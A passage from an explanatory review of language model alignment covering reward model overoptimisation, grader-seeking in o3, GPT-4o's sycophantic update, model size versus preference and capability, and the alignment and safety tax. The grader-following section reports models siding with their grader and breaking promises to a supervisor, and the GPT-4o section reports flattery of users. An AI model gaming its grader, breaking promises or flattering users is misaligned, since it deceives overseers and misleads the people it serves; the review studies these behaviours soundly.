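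They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT. The true reward, measured from zero at the start, followed

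- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly it fades. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward from best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the true reward to 0.75, even though the reward model rates the chosen answer higher. Halving β would double the peak true reward. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone by about 2.7 times that distance.

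Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then produces answers so long that this is no longer true. They had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

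With larger reward models, the true reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. More comparison data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model being trained mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model started higher than a 1.2-billion one and gained less, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between predicted and true reward was nearly equal. This suggests that small and large models are about equally likely to exploit a flawed reward model, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

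OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In this experiment, the penalty did not improve the true reward achievable at a given distance from that model. It worked like stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. The experiment also does not measure any difference between what people choose and what is good for them, because its "true" reward was itself a model of labellers' choices.

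Many developers have since adopted methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's choices are the measure of quality, so the problem persists without a reward model. Correcting for length during training did not solve it and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so length is worth checking whenever a small model wins a preference test. How the curve depends on the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it.

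### Do models learn to follow their grader?

Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate the reward model deliberately, because the models were not capable enough. A more capable model might learn which outputs get high scores from the automated grader used in training, and act on that knowledge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in OpenAI's o3. They used versions saved at four points in one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

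A model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
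3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how often each used a given style. The difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

Describing both the grader and the users matters because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing and change its style to please them.

Across 14 coding tests, the late version of o3 sided with the grader more than the early version did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This shift was specific to the grader, since o3's preference changed comparatively little over training when the documents set any two of the others against each other.

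Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues report in the full paper that the late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. Before seeing any documents, the late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so the large change came from learning that honesty would be rewarded.

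The trend comes from a single training run of one model family, measured mostly on short programming tasks in versions that had not yet had safety training, so it doesn't show how the released version of o3 behaved. It is still a reason to doubt good scores from a judge whose preferences a model can predict, since the model may behave differently when it isn't being scored.

### The update OpenAI withdrew for flattery

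In April 2025 users' approval misled OpenAI about GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which hundreds of millions of people already used. The company released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

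OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's published rules for its models, which include a section against sycophancy.

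In its first statement, quoted by Willison, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a version its own developer considers worse for them. OpenAI published neither the size of the preference nor any measure of harm, so we can't tell from this case how far approval and benefit had diverged. User feedback also helped persuade OpenAI to reverse the update over the weekend. People's public comments after several days of use were a better warning than their ratings of individual answers.

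### The demand to restore GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice, and many users objected to losing GPT-4o. The new system chose between a quick model and a slower reasoning one for each request. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint. Some users had lost a tool they relied on for work, or suspected that ChatGPT now sent their requests to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o's personality. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

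The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it in their menu by default, as Willison recorded. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he said that many people used ChatGPT as a kind of therapist or life coach, and that they seemed more attached to particular models than people had been to earlier technologies.

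These preferences are harder to dismiss than a vote between two answers, because many of the users had relied on GPT-4o for months and knew what they were giving up. Some also had practical reasons for wanting it. OpenAI (2026) says that subscribers asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used this feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

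It is unclear whether users' attachment to GPT-4o was good for them. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, but that some users might grieve for the model as they would for a friend. Both outcomes are plausible, but neither the protests nor the model's restoration shows how common they were.

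The protests also didn't show how many people preferred GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced its final retirement from ChatGPT in January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, or roughly 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate. That figure probably understates its appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it themselves, and newer models had some of its warmth by then. Still, a small, strongly attached group can dominate public complaints while most users switch to other models.

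### What preferences capture that benchmarks miss

Benchmarks can't replace preferences, because they seldom test whether an answer is clear, suits its reader or does what was asked. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using results from more than 4,000 models. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, average benchmark scores correctly predicted which of two models was more helpful 54% of the time by one measure and 48% by another, when chance would give 50%. Giving more weight to the most informative benchmark questions raised these figures to 78% and 62%.

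However, the preferences in that study came from reward models, which may score long, polished answers higher, as human raters do. Some of the preferences that the benchmarks failed to predict may therefore be for style that doesn't help the user.

An economic analysis of votes on Arena suggests that people reward capability more than style, especially in technical work. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence, and 71% for coding. Caoui infers welfare from the votes themselves, so the analysis cannot show that the votes track real benefit.

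Raters' preferences are a fair guide to usefulness on tasks where the raters wrote the request themselves and can see everything that matters in the answer. Someone choosing between two drafts of an email, two product names or two summaries of a report they have read is in a good position to judge which is more useful. Raters can also judge tone and whether an answer follows simple instructions, such as a length limit. Many of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent to InstructGPT were for tasks like these, although labellers judged the answers on the customers' behalf.

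Raters' preferences are a poor guide to usefulness when people ask because they don't know the answer, as with a medical or legal question, or when faults appear only later, as with code that looks right but fails in use. They can be the worst guide for personal advice, where the answer users like most may help them least.

Rater preference is also weak evidence of usefulness on hard problems if raters seldom pose any. On Scale AI's leaderboard, coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning 4.0%. Claude models that reasoned at length before answering beat the same models without the extra reasoning on difficult prompts, but had little advantage on easier ones. Difficult prompts were too rare for this to lift their overall rank. The overall ranking is useful for choosing a model for everyday chat, but it would mislead a company choosing one for difficult engineering work. Raters' choices would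 be better evidence for such tasks if raters could run the code or check the sources before voting.

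## When both models are aligned, does the larger one still win?

The InstructGPT comparison changed size and training together, so it can't show how a large model compares with a small one when both get the same training. In most experiments that hold alignment roughly fixed, the larger model wins. Its lead ranges from too small for raters to notice to decisive, depending mainly on how much knowledge or sustained accuracy the task requires.

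### Preference rates by size

Askell and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2021, before OpenAI published InstructGPT. They put their prompt of invented conversations in front of five models, with about 200 million to 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 400 billion tokens. Contractors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chatted with two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest reply at each turn. The interface shuffled the replies and held both models to the speed of the slower one, which partly hid their identities. About 6,000 comparisons gave these preference rates for the smaller model in each pair:

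| Smaller model | Against 800M | Against 3B | Against 13B | Against 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200M | 34% | 30% | 13% | 16% |
| 800M | – | 40% | 26% | 25% |
| 3B | – | – | 34% | 34% |
| 13B | – | – | – | 45% |

The larger model won every pairing. The researchers converted the results to Elo scores, the scale used to rank chess players, on which

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

where Δ is A's lead in points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a preference rate of 64%.

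Scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 200 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model in that range is 66 times the size of the smallest and beat it 87% of the time, a lead of about 330 points. That is roughly 180 points for each tenfold increase in size, so contractors would prefer a model ten times larger about 74% of the time.

If the gains from size had continued at the same rate, the 52-billion-parameter model would have beaten the 13-billion one in about 65% of comparisons, but it won only 55%. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two were equally capable, and blamed the result on the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to work quickly. Shortening the prompt from fourteen example conversations to one mattered about as much as the difference in size between these two models. With the shorter prompt, the 13-billion-parameter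 model won 44% of comparisons against the same model with the full prompt, and the 52-billion one won 47%.

A year later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* repeated the comparison with models trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred larger models both before and after RLHF, and the training added a similar number of Elo points at each size. On a logarithmic scale, a constant gain in points corresponds to multiplying the model's size by a constant factor, which is why the paper describes RLHF as a large effective gain in model size. By the slope in the 2021 data, training that makes people prefer a model to its earlier version 74% of the time is equivalent to a tenfold increase in parameters.

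The larger model can have the same training, though, and then it is ahead again. InstructGPT's victory over GPT-3 is consistent with this picture.

The exact slope in the 2022 experiment is uncertain for two reasons. Scores differed less between model sizes than in 2021, which the researchers attribute mainly to a change in how they sampled the models' answers. Also, the crowdworkers who judged the answers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

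### A task on which feedback training hardly helped

Some tasks depend far more on size than these preference rates suggest. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of these API models, so the parameter counts below are outside estimates.

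| Estimated parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 38.5%, although OpenAI's labellers had preferred InstructGPT when comparing models of those sizes. InstructGPT did slightly better than GPT-3 at the two smaller sizes and slightly worse at the two larger ones. Exact matching probably exaggerates the effect of size, because a sentence with one wrong word scores no better than one that ignores the instruction. Even so, better-written answers would not have made the small model usable for this task.

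The same study shows that the result depends on the task. When Scheurer and colleagues asked for summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones 35% of the time, compared with 19% for plain GPT-3. Feedback training nearly doubled this rate but did not improve precise editing.

### What a small amount of post-training can supply

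One explanation is that post-training changes how a model presents its answers more than what it can work out. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta that researchers fine-tuned on just 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves, keeping the answers uniform in style and the prompts varied. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had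 been through RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

The 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 won outright in the other 57% of cases. The experiment also relied on raters' preferences, which are strongly influenced by style. The experiment is good evidence that a thousand examples can teach a large base model to behave like an assistant, but weaker evidence that pretraining had supplied everything else that mattered. It doesn't show what the same examples would do for a small model.

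In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

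The imitators, however, did no better than their base models on benchmarks of factual knowledge, programming and academic subjects, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model steadily raised both the benchmark scores and the ratings. One question in the paper is how a certain family of learning algorithms improves on an older one. The imitator's answer has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its content is wrong throughout. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had trouble noticing the errors.

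The imitation models did learn facts when their training data focused on those facts. Gudibande and colleagues generated about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual benchmark, and fine-tuning on these brought the models' accuracy on that benchmark close to ChatGPT's. A developer can therefore bring a small model's performance close to a large one's on a narrow task by covering that task in post-training. Doing the same for everything ChatGPT could answer would take a far larger and more varied dataset. The study's imitation data was about a thousandth the size of the base models' pretraining data.

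How far the superficial alignment hypothesis holds depends partly on what it means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters rely on three separate observations: a model can be adapted with just a few examples, by changing just a few parameters, or with just a good prompt. Critics have exploited the lack of agreed definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities".

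### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Current post-training also includes long runs of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with an automatic check scoring each answer. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only does the second, a small model remains limited by what it learned in pretraining, however long the reinforcement learning runs.

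Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for the ceiling by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If it has a probability p of solving a problem on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An invented example shows how training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average success on a single try rises from 1% to 45%. With 256 tries, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model averages 50% across the two.

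Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better on a single try in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model correctly answered 25 of the hardest problems, and the researchers found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Unlike this training, distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems that a model could solve.

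For most users, only the gain on a single try matters. Someone who asks a question once doesn't get 256 answers, and even if they did, they might not recognise the right one. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model much more useful without adding to what it could solve in principle.

Later experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can also, under certain conditions, enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models learned from artificial arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations to solve. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only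 if every step was right.

On problems of two to ten operations, which pretraining had already covered, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first try but not pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when the training problems lie at the edge of what it can already do. They also found that skills carried over to problems set in an unfamiliar context when simple examples of that context made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1%.

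*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) targets problems that a model can barely solve or just fails to solve. Its method adds guidance from a teacher, then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The teacher supplied new ways of reasoning, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain all of the gains.

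According to Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, the dispute has no single answer because the outcome depends on the base model. Qu distinguishes three situations:

- The model can carry out every step of a solution and sometimes produces a complete one. Reinforcement learning makes the complete solutions more frequent.
- It can carry out every step but almost never puts them together. Reinforcement learning may teach the combination, provided that a complete solution turns up often enough during training to earn a reward.
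- It lacks some of the steps. It probably needs more pretraining-style data, worked examples or distillation before reinforcement learning can help.

In experiments with three small models, Qu found that some models still failed to improve after mastering every step, because they never produced a complete solution in training. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

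A larger model therefore probably has an advantage even when a small one receives identical training. If it has learned more of the component skills and produces complete solutions more often, the same reinforcement learning has more successes to reward. None of these experiments compares large and small commercial models, so the size of that advantage is unknown. The ceiling Yue and colleagues found may also be specific to the methods of early 2025. They suggested that longer training and training on many-step interactions with an environment might overcome it.

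### What more training compute is worth to people at work

Benchmarks and preference tests don't measure how well people work with a model. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) measured how quickly and how well 300 professional translators worked with models trained with different amounts of compute. Merali randomly assigned each translator to one of 13 models or to a control group that worked without a model. The translators translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and each text took about ten minutes. They earned $10 for the whole set and another $2 for each translation that three experienced graders scored at least 6 out of 7.

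A second study, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, by Merali (2025), covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They revised reports, analysed experiments, made slides and evaluated contracts, again with one of 13 models or none. The tasks took about 26 minutes each, and a grade of 5 or more out of 7 raised the pay from $15 to $30.

| Effect of ten times more training compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
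|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | about 6% less (not statistically significant) |
| Quality of work done with the model | 0.25 points higher | no change |
| Quality of the model's work alone | not reported | 0.51 points higher |

For translators, faster and better work together raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. The two time estimates are closer than they look, because the translation estimate is based on seconds saved and the other on the logarithm of time. Using the logarithm for translators too gives about 9%. The estimate for the second group is imprecise, and an effect of that size could easily arise by chance if compute made no difference.

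More compute helped slower translators far more than faster ones. Merali split the translators by how fast they had completed an initial task without AI. For each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half took 21.1% less time and the faster half 4.9% less. Experts therefore have less reason to want a larger model for this kind of work, at least for saving time.

In the second study, the stronger models' advantage in quality disappeared when people worked with them. On analysis and writing tasks, the weaker models scored around 3.5 out of 7 alone, and people working with them raised this to about 4.3. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 alone, but people working with them also ended up at about 4.3. The strongest models' unedited answers would on average have earned the bonus. Merali concludes that users bring the best output down towards their own standard. This isn't true of all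 work, since the translators' grades did rise with compute.

Gains were also smaller on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Having any model raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on multi-step tasks, and the $0.34 gain was not statistically significant. Participants used a plain chat window with limited access to tools, so this is weak evidence about current agents, which can operate the software themselves.

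Training compute is roughly six times a model's parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. A developer can therefore use ten times as much compute by training a model with ten times the parameters, training the same model on ten times the text, or increasing both about 3.2 times. The studies also didn't hold post-training fixed. Newer models tended to have both more compute and better training, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the effect of better training. Merali attributes 56% of the time saved each year to compute and 44% to better methods, but that split depends on the imprecise estimate above. The experiments give a reasonable idea of what workers gained from models trained with more compute, but only a rough idea of what they would gain from size alone.

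### Small and large models in the same product family

Many companies now sell or release a model in several sizes at once. These models usually have more in common with each other than with models from other companies, although a developer may train the smaller ones on the larger one's outputs, which narrows the gap between sizes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, from July 2026, consists of Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of price. OpenAI has not disclosed their sizes, so the assumption that Luna is the smallest is based on price and OpenAI's descriptions. Sol and Luna are nearly equal on at least one part of alignment. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* gives Sol 0.959 and Luna 0.957 on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, and 0.997 and 0.990 on those about non-violent wrongdoing, where 1 is a perfect score. These tests don't cover helpfulness or honesty.

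The gap in programming ability is modest. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Sol 80, Terra 77 and Luna 75 on an index that combines three tests of coding agents. Luna cost about 80% less per task than Sol. The gap is much wider when a model must find details in a very long input. On one such test, with inputs of half a million to a million tokens, Sol scored 73.8% and Luna 41.3%. LayerLens' *GPT-5.6 Benchmark Review*, from a company that sells model evaluations, recommends at least Terra for long documents and for agents that work over many turns.

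Alibaba's Qwen models have known parameter counts, so they can be compared by size. *CroissantMiner* (2026) had four sizes of Qwen3 read research papers and fill in a form about the datasets they describe. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) had Qwen 3.5 models try to reproduce known security flaws in software. The models shown here from both papers are dense.

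| Task | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Form fields with constrained answers (Qwen3, 4B and 32B) | 0.586 | 0.615 |
| Form fields needing long descriptions (Qwen3, 4B and 32B) | 0.272 | 0.484 |
| Easier security tasks (Qwen 3.5, 4B and 27B) | 14 of 18 runs solved | 17 of 18 runs solved |
| Harder security tasks (Qwen 3.5, 4B and 27B) | 0 of 12 runs solved | 1 of 12 runs solved |

An eightfold increase in parameters barely changed the scores for constrained fields but nearly doubled the score for long descriptions. On the security tasks, size made little difference where even the small model usually succeeded or where both models nearly always failed, though there were too few runs to measure the gap well. A Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion total parameters but only 3 billion active solved 13 of the 18 easier runs, about the same as the 4-billion and 9-billion dense models. Active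 parameters therefore seem to predict performance on this kind of work better than total parameters do.

Constraining the answer also narrows the gap on medical questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. The larger models led by an average of 8.7 percentage points when the models could choose from a list of answers, and by 13.4 when they had to produce the answer themselves. Two of the larger models were of undisclosed size, and replacing them with open models of published size reduced the leads to 7.2 and 10.9 points. A list gives a model something to recognise or rule out, so it needs to recall less. The gap between DeepSeek's V4 models is likewise much wider on factual recall than on reasoning.

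Size can matter for ordinary writing as well, at least among very small models. *WRAVAL* (2026) tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop on tasks such as shortening a text or making it more professional. The average score rose by 20.7% from the smallest of three Qwen3 models to the middle one, and by another 15.3% from the middle one to the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. The largest scored almost as high as the small commercial models run in data centres. Another language model did the scoring, so some of the gain may be in style.

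If a whole model family handles a task badly, using a larger model from that family doesn't solve the problem. *HABIT-Bench* (2026) tested whether assistants could infer a person's habits from scattered evidence in past conversations. With one memory system, accuracy rose from 29% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 33% with a 235-billion-parameter model, while random guessing would score 25%. With another memory system, the 14-billion-parameter model did best. The researchers warn that other parts of the set-up changed along with size, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

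Comparisons between companies are less predictable. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI says both Terra and Luna beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long professional tasks, at about one-sixteenth of the cost. But Fable 5 scored 80% to Sol's 64.6% on a set of software engineering problems, about 30% of which OpenAI considers broken. Neither company has disclosed the sizes of these models, so we can't tell from these results whether a smaller model beat a larger one.

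Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the software company Segment, writes in *Small Models Have Arrived* (2026) that Luna was good enough to search thousands of emails, research a topic and build a personalised news page for about ten cents. French-Owen still almost always uses the most capable and expensive models for coding, even though the gap on coding benchmarks is small. That may be sensible if the programmer's time spent finding and fixing one extra bug costs more than the cheaper model saves in fees.

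## How much capability does alignment cost, and does the cost depend on size?

Post-training makes a model more useful to most people, but it can also make the model worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-3 on human feedback, and they called the loss an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference between two scores:

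tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe).

Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests, and θ_pre and θ_safe are its parameters before and after safety training. A model whose score falls from 70 to 65 has an alignment tax of 5 points. If the score rises to 72 instead, the tax is −2, which researchers call an alignment bonus.

This definition covers only lost ability. Users also lose something when a model refuses a legitimate request it could have answered, and when a developer or government restricts who may use a capable model. Reducing one of these losses can increase another. For example, a request filter leaves the model's abilities intact but will block some people who meant no harm.

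### What InstructGPT lost on benchmarks

The clearest losses in the InstructGPT experiment were on three tests. SQuADv2 contains questions about a passage, including some the passage doesn't answer. DROP questions require arithmetic or comparison within a passage. The third test is French-to-English translation, scored by how closely the wording matches a reference translation (BLEU). The table gives results for prompts that included worked examples.

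| Test | Parameters | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 1.3B | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 6B | 62.3 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| SQuADv2 | 175B | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 1.3B | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP | 6B | 30.1 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| DROP | 175B | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | 1.3B | 31.4 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Translation | 6B | 35.5 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
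| Translation | 175B | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With RLHF alone, the largest model's scores fell the most on all three tests. On SQuADv2 and translation it scored below the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, so RLHF had lowered its scores by more than a hundredfold increase in size had raised them.

To remedy this, the researchers kept training the model on some of GPT-3's pretraining text during reinforcement learning, using the extra term in the objective described earlier, with eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated. This removed the loss on SQuADv2 for the two larger models and nearly removed it for the smallest. The 175-billion-parameter model remained about two points behind GPT-3 on DROP and three behind on translation. On HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations, it overtook GPT-3, scoring 82.0% against 79.1%.

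Mixing in this text doubled the training time. The researchers also tried a faster remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Even at a hundred times its usual strength, the penalty did not undo the losses, and the model's reward fell sharply. The penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, which probably did little to exercise skills such as translation.

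Without worked examples, the remaining losses look much worse. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3, even with the pretraining text. Four example passages closed most of that gap, which suggests that the model could still do much of the task but didn't answer in the expected form. DROP's F1 score compares the words of an answer with those of a short target. Suppose the target is "25 to 44" and a model replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44". The reply contains all three target words, but they make up only a third of it, so this correct answer scores 0.5, though it would serve a human reader just as well.

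Judging by labellers' preferences, this training was a net gain for most of OpenAI's customers. It was a trade-off for anyone who used GPT-3 mainly to translate and already wrote good prompts for it. Ouyang and colleagues cared about such cases because a large loss of capability gives people a reason to choose a more capable but unaligned model.

### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

Three months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported a different relationship with size. It averaged accuracy over seven tests, including general knowledge, common sense and story completion. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. With worked examples, the two larger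 models scored about the same before and after RLHF.

They found the same pattern in programming. They applied the usual RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code, using feedback data that contained hardly any code. The small models got worse at writing functions and the large ones got better. The gains were modest, and a base code model with a suitable prompt did slightly better.

The researchers suggested several reasons why large models might come off better:

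- Large models forget less of what they know when they learn something new, and they need fewer examples to learn it.
- The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited models of that size better than small ones.
- The test prompts listed the possible answers. This format tends to help large models and hurt small ones, which can make an improvement with size look sudden.

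OpenAI's results suggest that forgetting isn't the full explanation. If size alone protected a model, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT should have lost the least when trained without pretraining text, but it lost the most. The choice of tests doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because both teams used HellaSwag. On that test, OpenAI's largest model fell from 79.1% to 75.9% with RLHF alone, while Anthropic reported gains for its large models, also without pretraining text.

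The training methods must therefore matter too. One possible cause of the difference in benchmark scores is the size of the reward model. OpenAI's had 6 billion parameters, whereas Anthropic trained preference models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were harder to exploit. Neither team tested this explanation.

Anthropic's results with worked examples also limit what "bonus" means. RLHF seems to have taught the large models to manage without examples, but probably added little to what they could do when given examples. The many users who type a request without examples still benefit.

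In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviews the published trends and finds the evidence limited. Most comparisons cover two to five sizes from one model family. Some earlier results from Askell and colleagues fit Anthropic's pattern, since their prompt of invented conversations reduced large models' capability only a little. But on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the loss from the prompt did not depend on size.

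### The safety tax in reasoning models

Researchers returned to the question in 2025, when models that reason at length before answering became common. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary assistant on worked reasoning. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, in five passes through the data. They compared DirectRefusal, a dataset that puts the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, with SafeChain, which contains long reasoning written by another model.

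| Version of the 32B model | Competition maths (AIME24) | Science (GPQA) | Maths (MATH500) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
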